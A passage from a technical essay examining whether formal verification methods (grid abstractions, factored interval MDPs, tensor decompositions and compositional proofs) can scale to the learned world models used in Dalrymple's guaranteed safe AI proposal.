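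Froese and colleagues showed that this method was essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. The hypothesis implied that the time needed to find k mutually connected points in a network of points grows roughly like the number of points to the power k. They translated that problem into a ReLU network whose number of inputs is proportional to k. The translation is still valid, but the lower bound on finding the points lost its support when the hypothesis was refuted. Froese and colleagues also have separate results that rest on a weaker assumption, which the refutation leaves open. These rule out algorithms whose running time is a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) suggests that verifiers also can't count on real networks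 being easier to verify than specially constructed ones.

The new 3-SAT algorithm has not yet changed network verification in practice. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for it to improve on exhaustive search.

### The size of learned world models

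A learned world model must infer an internal state from past observations and actions, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026). In the Dreamer family, this is a latent state, a learned summary much smaller than the images it comes from. The agent can then practise on imagined sequences of latent states instead of acting in the real environment.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft. In its original configuration, one part of the latent state consists of 32 categorical variables with 32 possible values each. These allow 32³² = 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. The largest grid in the 2025 competition had about 2²² cells. A computer that checked a billion latent combinations per second would need more than 10³¹ years to check them all.

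The other part of the latent state is a recurrent state that carries information from one step to the next. In the largest original version, it has 4,096 continuous numbers. Even if each number's range is split into only two intervals, the complete latent state has 2⁴²⁵⁶ cells, or about 10¹²⁸¹. This is the size after compression, so a model can be compact enough to train efficiently and still be far too large for a grid.

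Models that generate video have even larger outputs. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, produces environments that a user can explore in real time, at 24 frames per second and a resolution of 720p. Each frame has 921,600 pixels, or about 2.8 million colour values. This is only a rough guide to the size of the model's state. Most frames could be described with fewer values, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. But the model also has to keep track of what is behind the viewer, outside the frame, if the place is to look the same when the viewer turns round.

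Wang and colleagues describe a general trend from modeling compact control variables to modeling whole scenes with objects and events. None of these models contains anything like the human body or the world economy, which Dalrymple and colleagues discuss as possible subjects for a safety guarantee.

The counts rule out checking every state one at a time, but verification may still be possible if the states have structure that a verifier can use. For example, 160 independent tosses of a fair coin also have 2¹⁶⁰ possible results, yet the probability of fewer than 50 heads can be calculated with a sum of 50 terms. But nobody designed the variables of a learned latent state to be independent, or to have any other property that would help a verifier.

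### An objection to Dalrymple's plan and his reply

David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) is the first author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal. In an online discussion of an earlier version of his plan, a commenter told him that model checking would be infeasible even in principle, because the world model would have too many states and actions. The commenter had in mind tools that query a neural network to build a finite Markov chain and then check the chain. Such a tool can run until it exhausts its computing budget, missing some combinations of state and action. Or it can group states together (coarse-graining) until the model fits the budget, but then the result depends on the quality of the grouping. The commenter asked whether Dalrymple had a way around this choice.

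Dalrymple agreed that verifying a real system would require coarse-graining, and he expected machine learning to produce most or all of it. He also agreed that more precise bounds would take more computing time. But he thought a guarantee from a coarse model could still be reliable, because a verifier can obtain bounds in finite time that are certain to hold for the original continuous model. He cited interval MDP abstractions as an example. If the bounds are too loose to justify confidence in a policy, nobody deploys it, so the project fails to produce a useful AI system but does not release a dangerous one.

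The grid method supports his point about soundness, because poorly chosen cells, or missing transitions that the verifier counts as failures, loosen its bounds without making them false. But the commenter's worry applies again if a learned coarse-graining has only estimated intervals, not proved ones. That worry should be taken seriously because, as Wang and colleagues point out, two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose a safe action.

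Refusing to deploy is safe, but it can make the verifier useless. Suppose that a developer will accept at most a 0.001 probability of catastrophe. If the verifier can prove only that a policy avoids failure with probability at least 0.952, the average lower bound in the best seven-variable grid result, it would have to reject the policy even if the true probability of failure were one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that are feasible to produce, for systems that can compete with AI without guarantees. A verifier that rejects every capable system would not achieve this, and developers might not use it.

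"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines guaranteed safety in a way that allows for limited computing power. When a proof is out of reach, an estimated upper bound on the probability of harm is enough, provided that the estimate converges as computing resources grow. But Chow and Tsitsiklis showed that convergence can be very slow. If a system lacks helpful structure, an estimate that is certain to converge may still need more computation than anyone will ever have.

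Dalrymple did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well either. In his reply, he wrote that the search for a proof would need help from powerful AI, and that the proof could combine several kinds of argument instead of using one coarse-graining of the whole model. This would require a framework for building world models out of parts. The commenter had suspected that this was the hard part of the plan. Dalrymple agreed and said it was the part to work on first.

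## The case for factoring: storing one variable at a time

The grid method has a simple counterpart to Dalrymple's hope of building world models out of parts. The verifier keeps the same cells but stores each variable's transition probabilities separately. The memory this saves grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the saving made the useful seven-variable result possible. But the number of cells stays the same, and computing time soon replaces memory as the limit.

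### Bounds for each variable instead of each pair of cells

A cell is a box, and the system lands in it only if every variable lands in its own interval. If the noise on each variable is independent of the noise on the others, the probability of landing in the box is a product:

T(t | x, u) = T₁(t₁ | x, u) × T₂(t₂ | x, u) × … × Tₙ(tₙ | x, u)

Here tᵢ is the interval that cell t covers on axis i, and Tᵢ is the marginal probability that variable i lands in it. Suppose each of the two rooms has a probability between 0.15 and 0.69 of cooling into the next half-degree interval. If the noise in the two rooms is independent, the probability that both do is between 0.02 and 0.48. The verifier can compute these joint bounds when it needs them, so it only has to store the bounds for each room.

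For every cell and action, a factored model holds two bounds for each of the κ intervals on each of the n axes, or 2nκ numbers. With κⁿ cells, the total is

κⁿ × 2nκ × |A| = 2nκⁿ⁺¹|A| numbers,

compared with 2κ²ⁿ|A| for a flat model. The factored model is smaller by a factor of κⁿ⁻¹/n. On a grid of four by five cells, this means 9 pairs of bounds for each cell and action instead of 20. With seven variables and 8 cells per axis, it means 56 pairs instead of about two million.

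Only the noise has to be independent. The next temperature of one room can still depend on the current temperature of the other, so the model needs a separate list of bounds for every combination of temperatures, and κⁿ remains in the formula.

### Finding the worst case one variable at a time

Mathiesen and colleagues call this kind of model an orthogonally decoupled IMDP. Its worst case ranges over a product ambiguity set, which contains every product of one-variable distributions that lie within their intervals. Robust value iteration becomes harder because the unknown probabilities multiply one another. Sorting the next cells and filling them with probability in order no longer finds the minimum, and nobody has an efficient method that finds it exactly.

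Mathiesen and colleagues instead use a recursion that gives a lower bound on it. The verifier first fixes the interval in which each variable except the last will land, and finds the worst distribution for the last variable by sorting and filling. It does this for every combination of the other variables' intervals, which leaves a table of values with one fewer axis. It then removes the remaining axes one at a time in the same way, until a single number is left.

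A small example shows what the recursion loses. Two robots carry a beam and drop it unless they finish the step level with each other. Each robot lands in a front cell or a back cell, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 for each cell, and the two robots' noise is independent.

| Method | Guaranteed probability of keeping the beam |
|---|---|
| Exact minimum over products | 0.48 |
| Recursion, one robot at a time | 0.40 |
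| Flat model with multiplied bounds | 0.32 |

In the exact worst case, one robot lands in front with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.6, so they are level with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. In the recursion, wherever the first robot lands, the second has a worst-case probability of only 0.4 of landing level with it, so the result is 0.40. This makes the second robot's distribution depend on where the first one landed, which independent noise rules out. Allowing these extra distributions can only lower the minimum, so the bound is still sound.

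The flat model in the last row multiplies the robots' bounds, which gives each of the four joint outcomes an interval of [0.16, 0.36]. Its worst case gives 0.16 to each of the two level outcomes. Every distribution the recursion considers also fits these intervals, because each of its factors respects the bounds for its own variable. The recursion is therefore never looser than a flat model built by multiplication, as Mathiesen and colleagues prove in general.

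The proof doesn't cover flat models built in other ways. IMPaCT finds its joint bounds by numerical optimization, and on one robot benchmark its average lower bound was slightly better, at 0.890 compared with 0.889 for the factored model. The factored model usually gave the better guarantee. For a four-variable building, its average lower bound was 0.263, compared with 0.174 for IMPaCT and 0.090 for multiplied bounds. For car parking, it was 0.269 instead of 0.213.

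As one benchmark, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a small world model, a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, to predict the motion of a pole balanced on a cart. The system has four state variables. Building a factored model with 192,000 cells took four minutes, compared with almost 12 hours for a flat one. But the average lower bound on the probability of staying safe for ten steps was only 0.004. Factoring saves memory, but the resulting guarantee is not useful if the cells are still too coarse for the system.

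### Time replaces memory as the limit

The six- and seven-variable test systems were much easier. At each step, every variable becomes 0.7 times its value, minus a tenth of one neighbour's value, plus noise. The system has to stay in the safe region for ten steps, and this rule pulls it back towards the middle. The factored models took megabytes or gigabytes instead of terabytes. The six-variable model took 237 megabytes and 9 seconds to build, and the seven-variable model took 2.3 gigabytes and 66 seconds.

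Robust value iteration was far slower. It took 360 seconds for six variables and 13,904 seconds (nearly four hours) for seven, about 39 times as long. The table below extends these results to larger systems with the same 8 cells per axis. Its storage figures come from the formula, which gives slightly less than the measured memory, partly because the real models have an extra state on each axis for leaving the region.

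| Variables | Cells | Factored storage | Time, growing 39-fold | Time, growing 64-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.1 million | 1.9 gigabytes | 3.9 hours (measured) | 3.9 hours (measured) |
| 8 | 17 million | 17 gigabytes | 6 days | 10 days |
| 9 | 134 million | 155 gigabytes | 8 months | 1.8 years |
| 10 | 1.1 billion | 1.4 terabytes | 25 years | 115 years |

A factored model of ten variables therefore needs about as much memory as a flat model of six. The 200-gigabyte machine that Mathiesen and colleagues used could hold a model of nine variables, but checking it would take months.

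The last column is there because 39 may be optimistic. For each starting cell, the recursion has to work through all κⁿ combinations of next intervals. One step over all the cells takes roughly κ²ⁿ operations, just as in a flat model, and each new variable multiplies this by κ², or 64. Mathiesen and colleagues calculate that sorting short lists instead of one long list makes the factored method faster, but only by a factor of about n. With seven variables, the recursion solves about 300,000 small sorting problems for every cell, action and step.

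Faster hardware helps as little here as it did with flat models. These tests ran on 12 processor cores, and a machine 40 times as fast could handle about one more variable in the same time.

Another drawback of factoring is that it requires a regular grid. A verifier with a flat model can split the cells whose status is in doubt and leave the rest unchanged, as Lahijanian and colleagues did, but a factored model needs the same divisions along the whole of each axis. Mathiesen and colleagues list this among their method's limitations.

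However, tighter bounds can make a coarser grid sufficient, as they did for Gracia and Lahijanian. Mathiesen and colleagues compared their method on the car-parking benchmark with SySCoRe, which uses ordinary transition probabilities and accounts for the grid's error separately. After 100 steps, the factored model had an average gap of 0.020 with 50 cells per axis, while SySCoRe had a gap of 0.029 with 300. This saved no memory in two dimensions, where the factored model took 36 megabytes and SySCoRe took 29. But in seven dimensions, using a sixth as many cells per axis would divide the total number of cells by about 280,000. Nobody has tested whether the advantage is as large in seven dimensions, because SySCoRe can grid only two-dimensional systems.

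### Why the noise has to be independent

If the noise is correlated, a factored model can give a false guarantee. Suppose a gust of wind always pushes one of the beam-carrying robots forwards and the other back. Each robot, taken alone, still lands in front with probability 0.5, which is within its interval of [0.4, 0.6]. But the two are never level, so they always drop the beam, and the recursion would still give a lower bound of 0.40 on the probability that they keep it.

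Wider intervals don't solve this. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) prove that no product ambiguity set can contain the true distribution of a system whose joint probabilities on the grid are not products. A flat model can represent the gust if its bounds come directly from the joint probabilities, because it can then give the level outcomes probability zero.

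The requirement is slightly weaker than full independence. Nazeri and colleagues give an example of two continuous variables that always have the same digits after the decimal point, yet fall into whole-number cells independently of each other. Some correlated systems can also be factored after a change of coordinates. If the noise is Gaussian and its correlations are the same everywhere, the verifier can choose new axes along which the noise is independent. But a safe region that was a box in the old coordinates will generally be tilted in the new ones, so many more cells will straddle its edges.

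Mathiesen and colleagues offer another partial remedy, which allows the noise to be a mixture of several Gaussian components. One component is selected at random, and each variable is then drawn independently from it. The variables can then be correlated overall. For the gust, one component would push the first robot forwards and the second back, and the other would do the reverse. The verifier builds a factored model for each component, bounds the probability of selecting it, and takes the worst combination. In a two-variable test with two components, this gave an average lower bound of 0.411, compared with 0.366 for a flat model, and used about a ninth of the memory.

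Mixtures of this kind can approximate any distribution as closely as desired, but each component needs its own set of bounds, and strongly correlated noise in many dimensions may require a very large number of components. The resulting bound is sound for the original system only if the verifier accounts for the approximation error. Whether noise in real environments is close enough to independent is a separate question.

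### Learning a factored model from data

So far, the verifier has had an equation for the system. Nazeri and colleagues build factored models from recorded examples of a state, an action and the state that followed, so the system's equations and noise can be unknown. Their method still requires independent noise, and also a known limit on how fast each variable's next value can change as the current state and action change. If that limit is too low, the guarantee fails.

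The method first collects the examples that start in a given cell with a given action. Each example records where one point in the cell went, but the bounds have to cover every point. Because the rate of change has a known limit, the method can bound how far from the observed next state any other point in the cell could have landed under the same noise. This gives a box around the observation.

The method then looks at one axis at a time and counts boxes. If a box lies entirely inside an interval on that axis, every point of the cell would have landed there, so the example counts towards the lower bound. If the box only touches the interval, some point might have landed there, so the example counts only towards the upper bound. The Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard statistical formula, turns these counts into bounds at a chosen confidence level.

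Nazeri and colleagues set the confidence for the whole model at 95% in their tests, so there is at most a 5% chance that the data were unrepresentative enough to make at least one bound wrong. This guarantee is weaker than the sound bounds of the earlier methods, but it covers all the bounds at once and any policy the verifier then chooses.

The largest test was a robot moving on a plane with friction, described by its position and velocity in two directions. The grid had 30 cells per axis, or 810,000 in total, and there were nine possible inputs. The factored model took 3.4 gigabytes, while a flat one would have taken 80 gigabytes, far more than the test computer's 18 gigabytes of memory. The saving was a factor of 24 rather than the 6,750 given by the formula, because both programs leave out transitions with negligible probability, which removes most of a flat table. The 70.4 terabytes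 given for the seven-variable linear system is the size of a table with nothing left out, so that comparison may also overstate the saving.

| Examples per cell and input | Certified probability of reaching the goal | Time to build the model | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 5.5 minutes | 7.3 billion |
| 5,000 | 0.79 | 25 minutes | 36 billion |
| 25,000 | 0.87 | 2.3 hours | 182 billion |

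The last column is the product of 810,000 cells, nine inputs and the number of examples for each cell-input pair. Each example covers one second of motion, so a single real robot would need about 5,800 years to collect the largest dataset and 230 years to collect the smallest. Nazeri and colleagues generated their data by simulation. The method suits cases where a fast simulator exists but its equations are hard to analyse, which is true of many learned world models.

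Factoring reduces the amount of data needed only modestly. The 5% allowance for error has to cover every bound in the model, and a factored model has far fewer bounds, so each can have a larger share. For the robot, the allowed chance that a single bound is wrong rises from about one in 240 trillion to one in 35 billion. But the number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of that chance. By Nazeri and colleagues' formula, estimating a probability to within 0.05 takes about 4,900 examples per cell and input with a factored model, a quarter fewer than the 6,600 needed with a flat one. Factoring doesn't change the number of cells that need their own examples, so a fifth variable with 30 cells would still multiply the data by about 30.

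The factored guarantees were nevertheless better on every system where both methods ran, especially when data were scarce. For a three-variable vehicle that had to drive round an obstacle, the certified success probability with 1,000 examples per cell and input was 0.0009 for the flat model and 0.27 for the factored model. With 25,000 examples, the probabilities were 0.86 and 0.92.

No amount of such data can certify that a system will stay safe forever. A finite set of examples cannot show that a transition never happens, so every upper bound on a transition's probability stays above zero, including the bounds on moving into an unsafe cell. In the worst case, the system faces this small probability again and again over an unlimited time until it fails. Nazeri and colleagues prove that the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is therefore exactly zero, even for a system that is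 almost certain to stay safe. Requiring safety only for a fixed number of steps can avoid this problem, as can a known limit on the size of the noise.

### When each variable depends on only a few others

Factoring transitions comes from probabilistic planning, where researchers have long used dynamic Bayesian networks. In these networks, arrows run from current variables to the next values they affect. For each next value, the network stores probabilities only for combinations of those variables' values. In 2015 Sadegh Soudjani, Alessandro Abate and Rupak Majumdar used these networks as abstractions of continuous systems with independent noise, and bounded the error for the task of staying in a safe region for a fixed number of steps.

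The networks can be much smaller than the factored models described above, which list the bounds for every full cell. If each variable depends on only k current variables, the verifier needs a list for each of their κᵏ combinations, and the total falls to

2nκᵏ⁺¹|A| numbers.

In the seven-variable linear system, each variable depends only on itself and one neighbour, so k = 2. With 8 cells per axis, the bounds would take 57 kilobytes instead of 1.9 gigabytes. A system of the same type with a thousand variables would need about 8 megabytes.

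Factoring removes the exponential growth from the description of the system, but the calculation still grows exponentially. A variable soon affects its neighbour's neighbour, and the probability of success depends on all the variables together. A thousand variables still give 8¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, each with its own value. Nazeri and colleagues point out that a compact description of the transitions does not by itself produce a compact value function or an easy planning problem, and they leave the use of sparse dependencies to future work. To avoid exponential growth, a method must also compress the values.

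### Compressing the values with tensors

A value function on a grid is a table with one axis per variable, which mathematicians call a tensor. Some tensors are sums of a few products:

V(x₁, …, xₘ) = sum over r from 1 to R of v₁ᵣ(x₁) × v₂ᵣ(x₂) × … × vₘᵣ(xₘ)

The number of products, R, is called the rank if no shorter sum exists. With m axes and κ cells per axis, the full table has κᵐ entries, but storing the products takes only Rmκ numbers. Gorodetsky and colleagues used this kind of structure for their aircraft controller, but they did not provide a sound bound.

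Wang, Sun and Haesaert (2025), in *Unraveling tensor structures in correct-by-design controller synthesis*, show how to keep this form throughout value iteration. They consider m separate subsystems, such as robots, each of which may have several variables. The next state of each robot can depend only on its own state, its own input and its own noise. Given this, the average of a product over the next states is the product of the averages, so the verifier can update the factor for each robot separately:

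average of v₁(x₁') × v₂(x₂') = average of v₁(x₁') × average of v₂(x₂')

The rank depends on the task. If two robots must both stay in their safe regions, there is only one product, and the rank stays at 1 however long they run. If both must be at their targets at the same moment, the task continues when the first robot is not at its target, or when the first is there and the second is not. Each case is a product of conditions on the separate robots, so covering both takes two products. Every step then turns each existing product into two and adds another for success, so after 20 steps there could be about a million.

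Wang and her co-authors control this growth by deleting products with small values. No product is negative, so a deletion can only lower the total, and the result is still a lower bound. The policy must also respect the structure, so each robot selects its input using only its own state and the stage that the shared task has reached. Their method for finding such a policy is a heuristic, so a better policy may exist, but the lower bound holds for the one it finds.

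For two subsystems with a position and a velocity each, the method handled a grid of 10¹² cells in 130 seconds, using 800 megabytes. A full table of values would have taken 8 terabytes. The reduction comes only from separating the subsystems. Each subsystem has its own complete grid, here with a million cells, so time and memory still grow exponentially with the number of variables in the largest one.

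These guarantees are for finite models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to continuous states in *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*. They calculated a small probability δ that the finite model of a robot fails to match the real robot in a given step, then subtracted the effect of these failures from the guarantee. In one test, four robots with two coordinates each had to complete a delivery task within 20 steps. With 1,200 cells per coordinate, the full grid would have had about 4 × 10²⁴ cells. The certified probability of success was about 0.62 for two of the reported starting arrangements and 0.16 for a third.

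Their largest test had 20 one-variable agents with 100 cells each, or 10⁴⁰ cells in total. The problem was easier than this number suggests, because each agent had to stay within its own range and none affected any other. The probability that all of them succeed is therefore the product of 20 separate probabilities. The mismatch was also large, with δ = 0.0717 for each agent. Even if no agent ever left its range in the finite model, the guaranteed probability for all 20 could be at most 0.23 after one step and 0.05 after two. A finer grid would help a great deal, and it is practical here because storage grows only in proportion to κ. In a test with 1,000 cells per agent, δ was 0.002, which would mean a loss of about 0.04 per step for 20 agents.

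The separation between agents is much harder to relax. The factored models of Mathiesen and colleagues allow every variable to affect every other, but they need a value for each joint cell. The tensor method avoids the joint cells, but it works only if the agents do not influence one another's motion and each condition in the task concerns only one agent. Even a rule that two robots must never occupy the same cell violates the second requirement. As a table, the rule has a 0 wherever the two positions are equal and a 1 everywhere else, and its rank is κ, the number of possible positions. With 1,200 positions, the verifier would need at least 1,200 products to express the rule for one pair of robots at one moment. Wang, Liu and colleagues leave tasks in which agents have to interact to future work.

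## The case for composition: verifying parts and combining the results

Unlike the tensor method, compositional verification avoids joint cells even when the agents influence one another's motion. It gives each subsystem its own small abstraction and treats the influence of the other subsystems as an outside disturbance. For 100 rooms with 20 temperature cells each, the separate abstractions have 2,000 cells in total, while a joint grid would have 20¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10¹³⁰.

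Each room's table also has to cover the temperatures in neighbouring rooms. If the rooms form a ring, every room has two neighbours, so its table needs an entry for each of 20³ = 8,000 combinations, and the 100 tables together need 800,000. The total grows in proportion to the number of rooms, but exponentially with the number of neighbours per room. A factored model still needs a value for every joint cell. Composition avoids this by proving a property of each part and then combining the proofs.

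### Measuring the drift between a part and its model

Imagine running a room and its finite model side by side, with the same noise. The model's temperature is always the centre of a cell, so the model rounds its temperature after every step, and the two can drift apart. Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2017), in *From Dissipativity Theory to Compositional Construction of Finite Markov Decision Processes*, bound the drift with a simulation function. This is a function S of the two states that is never negative and is small only if their outputs are close. It must also tend to shrink. In a simple form, the condition is

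average of S after the step ≤ c × S + g × (mismatch in the neighbours)² + r

The factor c is less than 1, so old differences shrink. The gain g limits how much the neighbours' mismatch adds, and r is the new error from rounding. For a room, S can be the squared difference between the two temperatures.

Suppose that the same inequality holds for the whole network, where there are no outside neighbours left. If the network and its model start together and r is at most (1 − c)ε², the probability that they ever differ by more than ε within H steps is at most

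1 − (1 − r/ε²)^H

This guarantee describes how closely the model follows the system, so one abstraction can serve many different requirements. The verifier must tighten each requirement by a safety margin. If ε is 0.5, to prove that real rooms stay between 19 and 21 °C, it has to show that the model's rooms stay between 19.5 and 20.5 °C.

The requirement that old differences fade is a real restriction, and neither the interval methods nor the dynamic Bayesian networks of Soudjani, Abate and Majumdar impose it. But as Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani (2018) point out in *Compositional (In)Finite Abstractions for Large-Scale Interconnected Stochastic Systems*, the error bound for those networks grows without limit as the noise weakens, while the bound from a simulation function does not.

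### Two conditions that keep errors finite

A mismatch in one room disturbs the next room, which disturbs the first in return. Suppose two parts each add a rounding error r and pick up at most g times the other's mismatch. The larger mismatch m then satisfies m ≤ gm + r, so m is at most r/(1 − g) when g is less than 1. This bound is 2r for g = 0.5 and about 33r for g = 0.97. If g is 1 or more, the inequality gives no upper bound.

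The small-gain condition extends this to a network. The verifier puts the gains into a matrix and checks that its spectral radius is less than 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which each pass through the network multiplies a mismatch in the long run. Another version requires the product of the gains around every loop to be less than 1. In a two-room example from the survey by Lavaei and colleagues, each room has a gain of 0.97 on the other. The product is 0.94, so the condition narrowly holds.

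Small-gain conditions consider only the size of each influence. Dissipativity conditions also use its direction, which can make a large difference. Suppose that two mismatches, a and b, change as follows:

a' = 0.6a + 0.6b

b' = 0.6b − 0.6a

If we consider only the size of a mismatch and ignore its sign, it could grow by a factor of 1.2 at each step, so the small-gain condition fails. But the cross terms cancel when the two squares are added, so a² + b² falls to 0.72 times its previous value at each step.

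To use such cancellations, a verifier replaces the neighbour term in the simulation function's inequality with a quadratic expression, zᵀXz, where z lists the mismatches in a part's inputs and in its outputs, and X is a matrix of weights. A function that satisfies this version is called a storage function, by analogy with stored energy. The verifier adds up the quadratic terms for all the parts, using a second matrix that describes how the parts are connected. If the total can never be positive, a weighted sum of the storage functions is a simulation function for the whole network. For some arrangements, including a ring of rooms, this condition can hold for any number of parts.

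Later work relaxed the requirements on the parts. *Compositional Abstraction of Large-Scale Stochastic Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and Zamani, 2019) allows subsystems that no controller could stabilize on their own, by requiring the mismatch to shrink over several steps instead of at every step. *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* (Wang, Liu and Jiang, 2026) proves a small-gain theorem whose condition must hold only near the boundary of the safe region. The theorem bounds the system's trajectories, not probabilities.

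### Results for 200 and 1,000 heated rooms

The 2017 dissipativity paper tested the method on a ring of 200 heated rooms, with temperature cells 0.005 degrees wide. Over ten steps of nine minutes, the network and its finite model stay within 0.63 degrees of each other with probability at least 0.9. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared temperature differences across all the rooms.

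The rounding errors of the rooms add up, so the guarantee weakens as the network grows. With the same settings, the paper's formula gives an upper bound on the probability of a larger drift of 0.09 for 200 rooms, 0.46 for 1,000 and 0.92 for 2,000. Smaller cells can offset this with a moderate increase in computation. The error term is proportional to the number of rooms times the square of the cell width, so five times as many rooms need cells about 2.2 times narrower to keep it the same. On a joint grid for 1,000 rooms, narrowing the cells by that much would multiply their number by about 10³⁵⁰.

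The 2018 paper reports a stronger result: with probability at least 0.98, none of 1,000 rooms differs from its model by more than 0.5 degrees in 100 steps. The paper's theorem uses the largest error of any part instead of the sum of the errors, so its bound does not grow with the network. But the proof assumes that the average of the largest mismatch is no greater than the largest of the average mismatches, which is false in general. If 1,000 independent parts each have a mismatch of 1 with probability 0.001 and no mismatch otherwise, every average is 0.001, but the average of the largest is 0.63.

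The result for the rooms is still correct, for a simpler reason. With the published parameters, a room keeps at most 0.4 of its own mismatch, picks up at most 0.1 of each neighbour's, and adds at most 0.0025 degrees by rounding. So while the temperatures remain on the grid, the largest mismatch cannot exceed 0.0025/(1 − 0.6), or 0.00625 degrees, however many rooms there are.

Reducing the margin from 0.5 to 0.00625 degrees makes the guarantee useful. The comfort band runs from 19 to 21 °C, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.21 degrees. A 0.5-degree margin narrows the band to between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, which even a controller that aims at exactly 20 °C on every step would miss about 1.7% of the time. With 1,000 rooms, about 17 would be outside the narrower band at any moment, so a verifier using this margin could prove almost nothing about comfort. With the smaller margin, it could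 prove a probability of about 0.80 that every room stays comfortable for all 100 steps. The true probability for this ideal controller is about 0.83.

Composition still leaves a grid inside each part, so the curse of dimensionality can return within a single subsystem, as the survey by Lavaei and colleagues warns. In another test in the 2018 paper, the method reduced each subsystem from five variables to one before laying the grid. When approximations follow one another like this, both the distances and the failure probabilities add up. Samari and colleagues describe data-driven methods that certify noise-free networks with no upper limit on the number of subsystems, but the number of samples these methods need can still grow exponentially with the size of each subsystem.

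### Guarantees that depend on the neighbours

Even when the model stays close to the system, the system itself fails more often as it grows. With the ideal controller, a single room leaves the comfort band within 100 steps with probability 0.0002, but the probability that at least one of 1,000 rooms does is 0.17. When the parts are not independent, a verifier can use the union bound, which limits the probability of at least one failure to the sum of the separate probabilities. For 100 parts with a failure probability of 0.001 each, this gives a bound of 0.1. To keep the total at 0.001, the verifier would have to prove a bound of 0.00001 for every part.

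But each part's bound may hold only while its neighbours stay within their own limits. Assume-guarantee reasoning makes this dependence explicit. The verifier proves that a room stays in its temperature band with high probability whatever its neighbours do, provided they stay in theirs. The rooms' proofs can rely on one another without being circular because a room's next temperature depends on its neighbours' current ones. Just before the first room leaves its band, its neighbours are all in theirs, so that room's own bound covers the failure. The probability that any room fails is therefore at most the sum of the rooms' individual failure bounds.

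The result depends heavily on what each controller can observe. Two neighbours within a degree of 20 °C can shift a room's next temperature by up to 0.2 degrees. If the controller can measure their temperatures and correct for them, each room's failure bound is 0.0002, and the total for 100 rooms is 0.02. Otherwise, these bounds rise to 0.007 and 0.7. A real ring would probably do much better, because the assumption allows both neighbours to stay at the same edge of their bands throughout, and they seldom stay there for long.

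An assumption can also be probabilistic. In 2013 Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman, David Parker and Hongyang Qu published rules that use such assumptions to verify finite models. Suppose that, with probability at least 0.99, a boiler never shuts down without first giving a warning. The verifier proves this for the boiler alone. It then checks that a pump avoids damage with probability at least 0.98 under all behaviour in which the warning is at least that reliable. The pump's guarantee then holds for the boiler and pump together. If each has 10,000 states, a joint model could have 100 million. The check on the pump needs only its own states and a few more to record whether the warning came. Somebody still has to find an assumption that is strong enough for the pump's guarantee to hold but weak enough for the boiler to meet.

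Some methods apply the same idea to systems without a known model. Samari and colleagues describe one from 2023 that uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy for each part, then combines the parts' success probabilities into a lower bound on the network's. They expect dissipativity methods to give less conservative guarantees for networks with many parts.

### Parts that run one after another

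Some systems pass through their parts in turn, as a robot does when it crosses a building room by room. Sequential composition treats each room as a separate Markov decision process with entrances and exits. The verifier computes the probability of reaching each exit from each entrance, then replaces the room with those probabilities, so the model of the building needs only the doors as states.

Verifying rooms separately is difficult because the best policy inside a room depends on what lies beyond it. Suppose one policy gets the robot to the left door with probability 0.9, another gets it to the right door with probability 0.7, and under either policy the robot otherwise gets stuck. If the robot's later chance of success is 0.5 from the left door and 0.95 from the right, the second policy is better, at 0.67 compared with 0.45. If the chance from the left door is 0.9 instead, the first policy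 is better, at 0.81. The verifier therefore has to keep every combination of exit probabilities that could be best in some setting, a set known as a Pareto curve. Kazuki Watanabe, Marck van der Vegt and colleagues showed in 2024 how to approximate these curves while keeping the final bounds sound.

The states of consecutive parts add up instead of multiplying, so the largest savings come from repetition. A verifier needs to analyse a hundred identical rooms only once. If each level of a design contains ten copies of the level below, ten levels contain ten billion copies of the smallest part but need only eleven analyses. This works best when each part has few exits, because more exits make the Pareto curves harder to compute. It does not help with a hundred rooms that all change temperature at the same time.

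### A language for joining world models

All these methods need a model that is already divided into parts. In June 2023, the Topos Institute, which works on the mathematics of combining systems, published a proposal by Dalrymple and Owen Lynch for a research programme on compositional world modelling. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the British research agency ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) argues that people will eventually be able to build models that they can audit and that cover the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends. ARIA later funded a programme on the subject.

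An early version of his plan called for a modelling language that could express several scientific explanations of the same thing, at different levels of detail and on different scales of space and time. For example, one model might describe a building's temperatures minute by minute, while another describes a city's daily demand for heat. Both would apply to the building, and the language would have to express how they fit together. Time, space and state could each be discrete or continuous. Like an IMDP, the language would represent uncertainty as a set of possible probability distributions instead of a single one.

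Some of the tools for combining models already exist. AlgebraicJulia, software that people at the Topos Institute helped develop, can assemble a large model from smaller ones using a diagram of how they connect. In 2022 Sophie Libkind and colleagues used this approach to build epidemic models from separate models of infection and of differences within the population. These tools can build and simulate a combined model, but a safety guarantee also needs a bound on the error at each point where two models connect.

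Simulation functions provide such bounds for the heated rooms, and they can relate a detailed model to a coarser one. But they require the differences between the models to shrink over time, and someone has to find a suitable function for every pair. No published language appears to join models of all the kinds in Dalrymple's plan and carry sound probability bounds from one level to the next.

Even a complete language would not guarantee easy verification, because the parts must interact weakly enough, or in a regular enough way, for their separate proofs to combine. Most learned world models, including DreamerV3, are not written in parts, so a verifier would first have to find a useful way to divide the model or obtain a smaller one.

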